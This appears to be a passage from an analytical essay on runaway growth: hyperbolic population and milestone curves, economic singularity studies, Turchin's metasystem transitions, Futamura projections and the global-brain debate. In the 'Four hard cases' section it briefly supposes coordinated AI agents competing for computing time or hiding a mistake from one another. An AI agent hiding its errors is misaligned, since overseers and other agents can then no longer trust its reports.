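Biologists usually assume that members of a growing population compete for food and space, so growth per head falls as numbers rise. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that creatures who can communicate might instead form coalitions against nature, which become more effective as they get larger, so growth per head rises with population. In their fitted formula, population *N* grows at a rate proportional to *N*^2.01, which corresponds to *r* = 2.01 in the power-law equation for self-improvement.

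The economist Michael Kremer proposed a more specific mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It has two parts:

1. Each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone can use it. Twice as many people therefore make technology grow at twice the percentage rate.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people, and population soon grows until living standards are back at subsistence. Population therefore rises with technology.

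Together, they mean that a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, which gives a hyperbola. In Jones's equation this is the case where *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0, so nobody duplicates anyone else's work and ideas never get harder to find. *r* is then 2, almost exactly the value von Foerster and colleagues found.

Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more technology by the time Europeans reached the others, and they had. The Americas had farming and cities but less advanced technology than the Old World. Australians and Tasmanians lived by hunting and gathering, Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tool, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.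 However, five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in ways other than size, such as which plants and animals people could farm.

The forecast went wrong because the second part of the model failed. Once people used higher incomes to raise their living standards and had smaller families, better technology no longer produced a matching increase in population. Kremer's fuller model allows for this by having population growth fall at high incomes.

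Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity, because the economy could no longer turn its gains into researchers as quickly. He suggests that AI might restore this feedback loop by turning money into researchers, as in models of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research. The old loop broke because people chose to have fewer children, which is no evidence that a loop running on chips will break too. But we can't use a curve fitted to births to predict when such a loop would take off.

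### Milestones since the birth of the galaxy

Some researchers have found the same curve over billions of years. Kurzweil illustrated his theory of accelerating change with several lists of major events. The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled one of them, which has 27 milestones from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov listed 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Korotayev (2018) analysed both lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*.

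He measured the gap between each milestone and the next and turned it into a rate. Modis puts the Renaissance 539 years ago and the Industrial Revolution 225 years ago, for example, so the gap is 314 years and the rate is 1/314 of a milestone per year. Korotayev then fitted the formula

*y* = *C*/(*t** − *t*)^*β*

where *y* is the rate in year *t* and *t** is the date of the singularity, which he chose to make the errors as small as possible. Here *β* is only the exponent of the curve, not Jones's measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

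| Series | *C* | *β* | Singularity | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's milestones, used by Kurzweil | 2.05 | 1.003 | 2029 | 99.89% |
| Panov's milestones | 1.89 | 1.01 | 2027 | 99.91% |

With *C* at about 2 and *β* at about 1, the rate is two divided by the number of years left. Milestones come once per thousand years when the singularity is 2,000 years away, and once per century when it is 200 years away. Korotayev found that a hyperbola fits the acceleration much better than the exponential curve Kurzweil had described.

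If the formula held to the end, milestones would come once a year by two years before the singularity, and every few days by the final week. Korotayev instead reads the dates as marking a turning point towards slower change, mainly because world population followed the same kind of curve towards 2027 and began to leave it in the early 1970s. He thinks the pace of technological change has also begun to fall, and cites studies of slowing scientific and economic growth. Other analysts of such series put the turning point earlier. Modis placed the fastest growth in complexity at around 2000, and Sergey Grinchenko found a singularity in 1981.

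The formula has no turning point, so Korotayev's forecast depends on the comparison with population and on the separate evidence of a slowdown. The comparison is rather weak, because population growth slowed when people chose smaller families, and this would slow technology only by reducing the number of researchers. The studies of a slowdown were all done before AI systems began to do much of AI research.

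In *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The world is on the threshold of the age of technological singularity"), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one because these years coincide with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. They expect a period of 15 to 20 years in which human evolution could take different paths, and recommend a close partnership between people and AI.

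This is a poor argument for near-certainty. The milestones contain no information about how hard it is to build human-level AI, and a curve through them would give the same dates even if nobody had ever built a computer that could learn. Human-level AI may well arrive in those years, but the case for expecting it then has to be based on evidence about AI.

### Milestones chosen with hindsight

A more basic objection is that the acceleration may come from how people choose milestones. We know far more about the last century than about any century of the Stone Age, and recent events seem more important to us. An author who tries to cover all of history will therefore tend to choose more events close to the present.

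This tendency alone can produce Korotayev's formula. Suppose each milestone on a list is half as old as the one before, such as 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. The gap after each milestone is then half that milestone's age, so the rate is two divided by the age. This is a hyperbola with *C* equal to 2 and *β* equal to 1, and its singularity is at the date when the author made the list.

Korotayev's dates for the singularity are nearly thirty years later than the lists, but this is only weak evidence against this explanation, because most of the milestones barely affect the date. For an event 10,000 years ago, moving the singularity by 29 years changes the predicted rate by only 0.3 per cent. The date depends mainly on the few milestones since the Renaissance, whose importance is hardest to judge because they are so recent.

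The close fit is also less impressive than it looks. The fastest rate in Modis's series is more than a hundred million times the slowest, and large errors look small on that scale. For example, his list has about 1.6 million years between the first stone tools and the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, roughly 50% longer than the simplified formula gives.

Korotayev had similar doubts. He has many complaints about the selection, dates and descriptions of the milestones, and says he took the calculations seriously only after he found that two lists, compiled independently by Modis and Panov with no shared sources, gave almost the same curve. Only one milestone has roughly the same name and date on both lists, and the lists hardly correspond for most of the period between the Cambrian explosion (the rapid appearance of many kinds of animal over 500 million years ago) and modern humans.

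The lack of overlap between the two lists of events rules out copying, but not a shared bias. Two people who both choose recent events more densely than older ones will get similar curves even if they choose different events. The lack of overlap also makes this worry worse, because if there were a definite set of great transitions to discover, two careful searches should have found more of the same ones.

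The agreement with population does not rule out a strong hindsight bias in Panov's list, even though nobody chooses how many people are alive. Korotayev cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that population multiplied by about 2.8 between successive revolutions on the list, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by a similar factor. But when population follows a hyperbola, the same is true of any list whose gaps shrink steadily towards the date at which the hyperbola becomes infinite. If the time left before that date falls by a factor of 2.7, population rises by a factor of 2.7.

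### Evidence from economic growth

Using economic data removes the need to choose milestones. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) defines a singularity as a point after which computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether this happens in his model depends mostly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as human labour.

Economists measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if businesses spend a larger share of their money on computers as computers get cheaper. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Hanson, describes a case in which the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is fixed and capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year. In this case, growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

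In a simplified calculation with an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises by about 2 per cent a year. If capital starts with 20 per cent of all income, it has about 50 per cent after 70 years and 80 per cent after 140. The economy's growth rate is capital's share multiplied by 10 per cent, so it rises from 2 per cent to 5 and then to 8, even if nobody reinvests the gains. With an elasticity below 1, labour would become the bottleneck and capital's share would fall.

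Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with economic data. According to Hanson, the best estimates contradict four of them. Productivity growth should rise as a singularity approaches, for example, but it was slowing. Capital's share of income should also approach 100 per cent. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Nordhaus as concluding that there will be no singularity before 2100.

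Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that the whole economy was not accelerating as his model describes when he ran them. They are much weaker evidence about AI research, which can speed up long before the rest of the economy does. His data also predate the recent rise in the use of AI, since he published the final version of the paper in 2021.

Researchers who fit curves to longer periods have found more acceleration. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, concluded that both population and economic output had grown faster than exponentially for most of recorded history, towards a common singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Like Korotayev, they expected a change to a different kind of growth, and they thought it had already begun because, by their figures, population growth had peaked in 1970.

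A single smooth curve treats wars, plagues and inventions as errors around the trend. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman built random shocks into the model, so that a good century raises the starting point for the next. He fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Because the shocks accumulate, the model gives a range of possible dates for the singularity, when output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. But growth since about 1970 had been slower than the model predicted. Roodman saw the infinity as a sign that the world economy might be unstable over the long run, rather than as a literal forecast.

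All of these studies depend on figures for the distant past, when nobody counted people or measured output. Ben Garfinkel made this his main criticism in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Many of the ancient figures are little more than guesses, and historians filled in some of them by assuming steady growth between other guesses. Garfinkel argued that the data cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly for thousands of years or jumped a few times, with agriculture and then with industry. A smooth hyperbola implies that growth should already be accelerating again, while a history of jumps leaves the timing of the next one open.

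More recent work partly supports him. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first, with a doubling time of roughly 2,000 years, and then gradually sped up. It became hyperbolic only around 1700, with the curve heading for a singularity in 2030. On this analysis, the hyperbola held for less than three centuries, so it looks more like a feature of industrialisation than a law of history. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of a "growth spiral" to about 1700, although his method assumes that humanity first had to get through exactly six very improbable steps.

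### One past, several singularities

Even where the population data are fairly reliable, they don't determine a single date for the singularity. *Hominid evolution* (2010) gives a hyperbola that agrees well with population before 2000 and has its singularity at about 2040. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of von Foerster's model, suggests trying a singularity in 2100 and an exponent of 1.17, which also fits reasonably well. This table compares that curve, scaled to give the same population for 1960, with the original. Figures are in billions.

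| Year | Singularity in 2026 | Singularity in 2100 | Historical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 5.4 | 7.8 |

In 1900 the actual population lay between the two curves, and in 1960 the totals would not have ruled out either curve. By 2020, one curve gives almost five times as many people as the other. The growth rate in 1960 would have favoured the curve with the earlier singularity, but that curve turned out to be much less accurate.

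Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date a margin of five and a half years. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. These margins measure how precisely the data fix the date if population keeps following the formula, which it stopped doing. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the Tiroler Tageszeitung, describes the mistake as treating a temporary pattern in population as a timeless law.

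The formula may also be an approximation that is inaccurate near its singularity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola from a more general equation in which each person's contribution to growth rises with population. The derivation is accurate only while this feedback has a small effect, and close to the singularity the effect is enormous. The more general equation could still reach infinity, since its feedback is even stronger than the hyperbola's.

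A curve that fits the past well can still show that growth was faster than any one exponential over the period the data cover. It can also suggest a mechanism, as von Foerster's curve suggested a loop between people and ideas. The mechanism is a better guide to the future than the curve, because part of it can fail before the total falls below the curve. By the late 1970s, birth rates already showed that better technology was no longer producing ever faster population growth, although world population stayed above the doomsday formula's prediction for about another fifteen years.

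## Metasystem transition: a new level of control

Turchin's theory describes a mechanism but doesn't give a growth curve. He wanted to explain all of evolution, from the first living cells to modern science, by one kind of recurring event. He first used the idea to analyse the languages and symbols of science, and later found that it also seemed to fit the history of life.

In *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, Turchin gives two definitions of a metasystem transition, one of them structural. At every stage of evolution, an organism has a highest controlling device, which is the newest part of its control system. A metasystem transition occurs when this device multiplies and a new part arises that joins the copies together and controls them. If the copies are A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and the new part is X, then X and the copies together form a metasystem.

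The other definition concerns what the system does. A new activity controls the one that used to be at the top, as in the thermostat example. In practice, something the environment used to fix becomes variable, so trial and error can work on it. This definition is often easier to apply, because we may know what an animal can do without knowing how its nerves produce the behaviour.

The two definitions do not always agree. Principia Cybernetica acknowledges that when cells first joined into animals, the only "control" may have been whatever held them together. Turchin regards this joining as a change of structure alone, which cannot be described in terms of function, so he does not give it a separate step in his main sequence.

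### From movement to culture

The sequence consists of six transitions. Each has a formula, which names the old activity and the new one that controls it.

| Formula | Before the transition | After the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Control of position = movement | The parts of a cell lie wherever chance puts them | Membranes, cilia and flagella move them |
| Control of movement = irritability (simple reflex) | Movement has no connection with the surroundings | A stimulus at one place spreads through the cell and changes its movement |
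| Control of irritability = complex reflex | A stimulus directly produces a response | A nerve net comes in between, and the response also depends on the animal's goal |
| Control of reflexes = associating | The animal reacts in the same way all its life | Experience creates new connections |
| Control of associating = thinking | The animal connects only things that it has met together | A person can connect any two ideas |
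| Control of thinking = culture | Each individual's picture of the world ends with its own brain | Language lets people build a shared picture |

The first formula uses "control" loosely. A cell that swims at random has no goal and senses nothing, so it changes its position but does not control it the way a thermostat controls a room's temperature. Control in this stricter sense appears clearly only at the third step, where an animal's response depends on what it is trying to achieve.

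Pavlov studied the step to associating. A dog salivates at food from birth. If it hears a whistle every time it is fed, it comes to salivate at the whistle alone, so its reflexes depend on its history.

Turchin illustrates the next step, thinking, with an example. Suppose an animal is in situation A and needs to reach Z. It knows that A can lead to B, C or D, that D can lead to G, H, I or J, and that I can lead to B, C or Z. None of these associations leads straight from A to Z, so the animal does nothing or tries actions in no particular order. A person can imagine having reached B, see that this doesn't help, and go on until she has put together the route A → D → I → Z. A dog may know that it can move a bench and that it can jump a fence from a bench, but it won't drag the bench to the fence unless someone trains it to. Turchin presents this account as a hypothesis, and he admits that apes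 come close to thinking in this way, since they can stack boxes to reach food.

The last step depends on language. People recognise up to about four objects at a glance. A scout can keep track of more by bending a finger for every enemy who enters a cave and straightening one for every enemy who leaves. His fingers serve as an extension of his brain. When he reports the number to his tribe, the others can use his model of the cave without having seen it. Turchin concludes that society is a kind of super-being, and that its culture controls how its members think.

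This is the least clear formula of the six. Language changes what people can think, but it is hard to say what goal a culture has, or which part of it detects a departure from that goal and corrects it.

Some ants are so well adapted to colony life that they cannot survive outside it, and Turchin accepts that the anthill is a metasystem. He nevertheless calls it a "blind alley", because the ants cooperate only in basic functions and create no new models of the world. A metasystem transition therefore doesn't guarantee further development. To tell a step forward from a dead end, Turchin has to judge what the new level makes possible, and his definition gives no rule for this.

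### Why the controlled units multiply

The theory's growth mechanism is the law of branching growth of the penultimate level, which is the level directly below the new controller, such as the cells in an animal. Turchin argues that the controller starts to form while there are still few units and then causes them to multiply, because extra units become useful only when something can coordinate them.

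Principia Cybernetica Web's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* explains why the process has to start small. Evolution finds working arrangements by trial and error, and the number of possible arrangements rises very quickly with the number of parts. If each pair of parts can be either connected or unconnected, four parts allow 64 patterns and twenty parts allow more than 10^57. Trial and error has almost no chance of finding the right pattern for twenty parts. But if evolution finds a pattern that works with four parts, it can add more parts later.

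Nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, are one example. Once sequences of nucleotides coded for proteins, DNA and RNA molecules grew to contain many thousands of nucleotides. Cells also multiplied once they could cooperate. Turchin applies the law to the brain as well. Once people could control their associations, the brain's devices for forming associations multiplied, and he cites the large human cortex as evidence.

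The third standard example is people. In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, Last (2015) reports that groups of great apes have at most about 50 members, human bands and tribes typically have 100 to 250, the smallest farming chiefdoms had 1,000 to 10,000, and the largest agricultural empires had 10 to 100 million. In Last's account, each increase required a new medium of information (language, then writing, then print) and a new source of energy (hunted meat, then farming, then fossil fuels).

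These figures show that the units multiplied, but not that control came first. Last writes that larger populations increased the need for administration, and that printing developed in response to larger and more complex societies. This sequence is closer to the one Turchin rejected. More food would also have increased the population, whoever governed it. The most defensible version of the law is therefore the one on the Principia Cybernetica page, in which control and multiplication reinforce each other. A greater variety of units makes better control worthwhile, which in turn makes more units useful.

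This is positive feedback, but nobody in this tradition expects a single transition to run away. Change speeds up and then slows as the system approaches a new equilibrium, which Last draws as an S-shaped curve. A standard equation for such a curve is

d*n*/d*t* = *gn*(1 − *n*/*K*)

where *n* is the number of units, *g* is their initial growth rate and *K* is the largest number that the system can support. In these terms, the law predicts that a transition raises *K* and that *n* then rises towards it. It gives no value for either *g* or *K*. Suppose a transition raises *K* from 100 to 10,000, and *n* starts at 100. If *g* is 1 per cent a year, *n* reaches 5,000 after about 460 years. If *g* is 1 per cent per million years, it takes 460 million years. Both histories fit the law equally well. So do a small roundworm with about a thousand cells and a person with tens of trillions.

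The law also doesn't predict when the next transition will happen. Growth would accelerate over a series of transitions only if each one brought the next one sooner. Turchin's reason to expect this since human beings appeared is that people can test ideas in their heads, whereas natural selection needs many generations. He writes that the pace of evolution rises "manyfold" but doesn't put a number on it. The series also needs something that keeps producing transitions. Turchin calls a system that does this an ultrametasystem, and his example is industry, where people drive the transitions by always looking for a better tool.

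Last does find that the transitions have accelerated. The transition to hunting took hundreds of thousands of years or more, farming took thousands, and industry has taken centuries. But three rough durations are too few to determine a curve, and they depend on when one thinks each transition began, much as the curves through cosmic milestones depend on who chose the milestones. Last leaves open whether there will be a fourth transition. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transition Theory* likewise offers only a first glimpse of the future from extending its sequence. The sequence gives the order of the steps but not the intervals between them, so extending it could hardly show more.

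### Constraint in place of control

In 1995 Francis Heylighen, one of the editors of Principia Cybernetica, restated the theory in terms of two simpler ideas, variety and constraint. Variety is the range of states something can be in, and a constraint is anything that rules some of them out. Two lamps that can each be on or off have four combined states. If an electrician wires them so that they are always on or off together, only two remain. The wiring is a constraint, and in Heylighen's terms it makes the two lamps a system.

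In a metasystem, the constraint itself must vary, and something must constrain how it varies. Suppose the electrician adds a switch that changes the constraint on the lamps. In the first position, the lamps are either both on or both off, and in the second, exactly one is on. If a timer puts the switch in the first position by day and the second by night, the timer constrains how the constraint changes, and the whole arrangement is a metasystem. Permanently wiring the two lamps to two more would only produce a larger system.

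In this scheme, control is the special case in which a separate system imposes the constraint, as the timer does. Many other cases have no separate controller. Heylighen, for example, counts sexual reproduction as a metasystem transition. Principia Cybernetica explains that a sexual organism never copies itself exactly, so it is the species that persists, with its more or less stable gene pool. The genes can recombine in countless ways, but only within the species. Turchin's structural definition would require an X that controls all this, and there is no obvious candidate.

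Markets raise the same question about control. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, point out that in a perfectly competitive market at equilibrium, a seller whose price is far from the going rate will be driven out of business. They leave open whether the market controls its participants, but it certainly constrains them.

Heylighen's version also explains why the units multiply, since more variety makes more constraint useful, and vice versa. It treats a transition as a phase of faster change within a continuous process, so a transition may have no exact starting point. Its disadvantage is that it is broad enough to put two lamps and a timer in the same category as the origin of animals.

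William Powers, the founder of Perceptual Control Theory, took a much stricter view, requiring a control system to have a goal, a sensor, and a means of comparing the two and acting on the difference. He argued that individual people have all of these but societies don't, so there is no control above the level of the individual. Heylighen and Campbell take a position between Powers and Turchin. They define social control as any constraint that makes people act more for the benefit of their group than they otherwise would. Under this definition, fines for polluting a river count as control, even if nobody can find a single mind or goal behind the society that imposes them.

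### Reproduction and conflict

Biologists have a related theory with stricter conditions. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry observed that in many of the great changes in the history of life, units that could once reproduce on their own could afterwards do so only as parts of a larger whole. For example, mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that lived independently, but they can now multiply only inside cells.

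Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also asked why competition between the parts doesn't destroy the whole. Turchin's definition does not cover this serious problem. Heylighen and Campbell illustrate it with trees in a forest. A tree that grows slightly taller takes light from its neighbours, so they have to grow taller too. Each tree then gets as much light as before, but it has used more resources to grow wood and is easier for the wind to blow down. Any tree that stopped competing would be shaded by the others. The forest as a whole would do better if all the trees stayed short, but natural selection acts on the individual trees.

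Most animals solve this problem by growing from a single fertilised egg, so an animal's cells all have nearly the same genes. A muscle cell that leaves no descendants still helps to pass on copies of its genes through the animal's eggs or sperm. A cancer cell multiplies at the expense of the other cells, but its descendants usually die with the animal.

Last uses "metasystem" and "major transition" interchangeably. The two ideas overlap, but some events fit only one of them. Control of associating is one of Turchin's most important steps, but it takes place inside the brain and joins no units that used to reproduce independently. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry count ant colonies as a major transition, while Turchin considers them a blind alley. The biologists also list the joining of separate genes into chromosomes, because linked genes are copied together, although no new part arises to control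 them.

Human society is on both lists, but it meets the biologists' conditions poorly. In many ant species the workers rarely or never breed, so they have little to gain by competing with the colony. People have their own children and compete with those they cooperate with. Heylighen and Campbell therefore describe human society as only a weakly integrated metasystem. It depends on conscience, law, markets and people watching one another, all of which work imperfectly.

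The biologists' conditions are easier to apply in doubtful cases, because one can check whether the parts still reproduce on their own. But like Turchin's theory, they give no rate of growth and no date for the next transition.

### A program that works on programs

Computing provides an example in which every step is exact, whereas in biology it is often unclear what controls what. A mechanical calculator can only do arithmetic. In the design associated with von Neumann, a program controls the arithmetic, and the computer stores this program in the same form as any other data. Principia Cybernetica counts this as a metasystem transition. Because programs are stored as data, one program can also work on another.

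Turchin used this possibility in a technique he called supercompilation. A supercompiler works out how a program would run when some of its inputs are still unknown, then writes a new program that gives the same results in fewer steps. A program specialiser, or partial evaluator, does a simpler version of this. It takes a program and part of its input, and writes a new program that needs only the rest of the input.

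*Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (Williams and Perugini, 2016) illustrates this with a program that raises a number *b* to the power *e*. Given this program and the value *e* = 2, the specialiser produces a program that squares numbers. The new program can calculate *b* × *b* directly, without counting its multiplications as the original might have to.

In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura described what happens when the known part of the input is itself a program. His idea relies on the difference between an interpreter and a compiler. An interpreter takes a program written in some language, together with the program's input, and carries out the instructions one by one. A compiler translates the program once, and the computer can then run the translation directly. Let spec(*P*, *x*) be the program that results from specialising program *P* to input *x*. The three Futamura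 projections are then:

| Projection | Formula | Result | What the result does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | spec(interpreter, program) | Compiled program | Turns the program's input into its output |
| Second | spec(spec, interpreter) | Compiler | Turns a program into a compiled program |
| Third | spec(spec, spec) | Compiler generator | Turns an interpreter into a compiler |

In the first projection, the program stays the same while its input changes, so the specialiser can do in advance the interpreter's work of reading the program. Someone who compiles many C programs this way uses the same C interpreter every time. The second projection therefore specialises the specialiser to that interpreter, which gives a C compiler. Someone who makes compilers for C, Perl and other languages this way changes only the interpreter. The third projection therefore fixes everything except the interpreter,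 and the result can make a compiler for any language that has a suitable interpreter. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), researchers in Copenhagen first carried out all three projections on a computer in 1985.

Each projection makes the process used in the previous one the object of another process, so the earlier activity comes under control. This fits Turchin's functional formula. To get each formula from the previous one, we drop the last item in the brackets and add "spec" as the first. The series stops after three steps because doing this to spec(spec, spec) gives spec(spec, spec) again.

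The same result follows from what the compiler generator, *G*, does. *G* is the specialiser specialised to itself, so given any program *x*, it produces spec(spec, *x*). If *x* is the specialiser, the output is spec(spec, spec), which is merely *G* again.

*Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?* (Glück, 2009) credits this observation to Futamura. Williams and Perugini report the converse, that repeated self-application of a specialiser can produce any compiler generator that reproduces itself in this way.

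A fourth step can still produce something new if it uses a different specialiser. *An experiment with the fourth Futamura projection* describes how an existing specialiser called Unmix turned two others into two new compiler generators. But what was new came from those two specialisers, which people had written. Self-application isn't even essential. *Bootstrapping compiler generators from partial evaluators*, a talk by Glück, describes a three-step method that doesn't use double self-application. It produced the same compiler generator that earlier researchers had obtained with double self-application, but faster.

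The gains in speed are also easy to overestimate, because the three projections speed up different jobs. The first makes a program run faster, the second makes compiling faster, and the third makes producing compilers faster. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) calculates that if each projection brings a tenfold speed-up, all three together bring a thousandfold one. But the compiler from the second projection produces exactly the same compiled program as the first projection does, so the program itself would run only ten times as fast.

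In practice, programmers write most compilers by other means. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) explains that a specialiser will not find every possible improvement, and that compiler writers often prefer to program the rest by hand.

The series ends because a specialiser never changes what a program computes. Applying a specialiser to itself can save time, but doesn't produce a better method of specialising. An AI system that designs its successor does not have this limit, because the successor can compute something different. However, the example shows that a process can be applied to itself without starting runaway growth.

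### Four hard cases

Some modern systems meet one definition but not another. The table compares four of them with Turchin's conditions and with those of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry.

| System | Many similar units? | A new level that controls them? | Units reproduce only through the whole? | Conflict between units under control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm | Yes | Yes, unless Powers is right | No | Partly |
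| The Internet | Yes | Doubtful | No | Partly |
| A coordinator directing thousands of AI agents | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Depends on the agents' goals |
| A person and an AI system | No | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |

A firm seems to be a clear case of control, since it may have a sales target, accounts that show whether sales are below it, and managers who can cut prices in response. Powers would reply that the managers do the controlling, each for their own reasons. The firm's boundary is also hard to define. Heylighen and Campbell ask whether an employee still belongs to the firm while watching television at home. These doubts probably don't exclude the firm under Turchin's definition, but it fails the biologists' definition because employees can resign and can have children without their employer's help. Their interests also differ from the firm's, which is why it needs supervision, contracts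 and bonuses.

The Internet has the units, and they multiplied as the law of branching growth predicts, from a few hundred connected computers in the early 1980s to billions of devices, but it has no obvious X. Common rules determine how the machines exchange data, and many machines slow down when the network is congested, but each adjusts only its own connections. No central part adjusts the whole network towards a goal. The Internet therefore fits Heylighen's definition better than Turchin's. Last treats it as the possible information medium for a future transition, which would also need new controls at a global level. Even in his account, then, the Internet alone is not yet a metasystem transition, and the idea that it could become part of a global brain is a stronger claim.

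A coordinator of thousands of AI agents fits Turchin's structural definition better than most of his own examples. The agents can be exact copies, and the coordinator controls their activity by assigning tasks and checking results. There is also a reason to expand the penultimate level, the agents, because better coordination makes it worth running more of them. If each agent reports once an hour and the coordinator needs ten seconds per report, it can direct 360 agents. Another coordinator above 360 such groups would allow 129,600 agents, though no individual agent would be more capable than before.

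It is less certain that the coordinator is the top level. If it can start and stop agents, it controls their reproduction as well as their work. But a company decides how many chips the agents may use and can switch the whole system off. Principia Cybernetica notes that a human user is always at the top of the hierarchy when computers are used, so it often leaves the user out of its descriptions. The user is the most important part to include when describing autonomous agents.

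Whether agents conflict depends on their goals. Identical copies working towards a single goal have little reason to compete, like the cells of one animal. Agents that each aim for a high score on their own task may compete even if they run the same program. One might take computing time that another needs more, or hide a mistake that another will have to correct.

The partnership between a person and an AI system is the most speculative case. Principia Cybernetica allows a transition to involve only one unit, so the lack of many similar units is not a serious obstacle. The main difficulty is deciding which partner controls the other. When someone uses an AI system to write a letter, the person sets the goal and the system is a tool. When a recommendation system selects what the same person reads, it partly controls the person. If neither consistently controls the other, the relationship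 is more like a lichen, in which an alga and a fungus each supply something the other needs.

In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could become a new kind of evolutionary individual. They argued that as the two become more dependent on each other, natural selection might start to act on them as a unit.

Growing dependence is the easier condition to meet. Many people already rely on AI systems for work and advice, and the systems rely on people for electricity, chips and data. But for selection to act on the combination, different human-AI pairs would have to leave different numbers of descendants, and the descendants would have to inherit the pairing. Mitochondria meet this condition because a mother passes them on in her eggs. Companies copy AI systems to millions of users at once, so a child will probably grow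 up with whichever system is on sale at the time, rather than inherit her mother's.

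## Where the three accounts agree and conflict

The three accounts give different answers to most questions about runaway growth.

| | Intelligence explosion | Singularity | Metasystem transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | The ability of machines, above all at designing machines | The pace of change, or the part of the future that nobody can predict | The number of units under a new controller and, over a series, the number of levels |
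| Source of feedback | Each AI system helps to build the next | People use technology to make better technology; for Vinge, greater minds make still greater ones | Better control makes more units useful, and more units make better control worthwhile |
| Shape of growth | Any rapid rise; under the strong definition, a finite-time singularity | Exponential, doubly exponential or hyperbolic, depending on the author | An S-curve for each transition; no fixed shape for a series |
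| What can stop it | Diminishing returns, scarce inputs, a ceiling, or a decision to stop | An exhausted technology with no replacement, or too few new researchers | Conflict between the units, or a dead end such as Turchin's anthill |
| Place of humans | They build the first systems and may then become unnecessary | They merge with machines (Kurzweil) or can no longer foresee events (Vinge) | They are usually units in the larger system |
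| Level of abstraction | Low: it concerns AI systems and their design | Highest in its barest form, which needs only a quantity and a curve | High: it covers any systems that can come under control |

All three accounts hold that the results of growth can drive further growth, and that something may stop it. Many of their differences don't conflict, because the number of cells in an animal, the pace of invention and the ability of an AI system can all grow at once. Their claims about humans are harder to reconcile. If superhuman intelligence can arise only in a network that includes people, machines cannot reach it just by designing one another. Francis Heylighen and David Chalmers disagreed about this in 2012.

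### The global brain

The global brain is the network of people, computers and sensors regarded as one distributed intelligence. Heylighen has long argued that superhuman intelligence will arise in this network rather than in a single machine. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he compares the network to a nervous system for the planet, in which people and AI systems constantly exchange data and suggestions and make up for each other's weaknesses.

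Suppose a new viral disease appears. Doctors in one city report unusual symptoms, a laboratory elsewhere reads the virus's genes, and an AI system proposes drugs that might block it. Other laboratories test the drugs, and their results improve the next proposals. No participant could do all of this alone, and the network gets better at it as people add instruments and train models on the results.

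The hypothesis has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a network can solve problems that none of its members could solve, as science and the companies that build airliners already do. In the strong form, the network as a whole observes the world and steers itself. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes something of this kind, a worldwide prediction system that would model the Earth and its societies, use the model to anticipate possible futures, and feed what it learned back into collective decisions. Only the strong form clearly meets Turchin's condition that a new level controls the old ones. In the disease example, nothing controls the doctors and laboratories as a group.

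A global brain might also grow too slowly to matter. In his commentary on Chalmers's paper, Hanson argued that cultural development and rising IQ scores would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that this ignored the time it would take. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise by only 90 points in 300 years. Culture and the economy are more powerful, but they took about 100,000 years to raise the intelligence of human communities by as much as Hanson's argument requires, and Chalmers saw little reason to expect a similar rise within centuries.

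Adding AI systems to the global brain could make it grow much faster. If those systems also help build better AI systems, the global brain contains the loop that drives an intelligence explosion.

### Heylighen against Chalmers

Heylighen's commentary has the title *A brain in a vat cannot break out* (2012). Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence depends on rich, continuous interaction with the world.
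2. A program that works only on itself gets nothing new from the world.
3. A process that keeps working on its own results tends to settle at a fixed point, where another round changes nothing.
4. So a closed AI system will stop improving, and superhuman intelligence will have to come from an open network.

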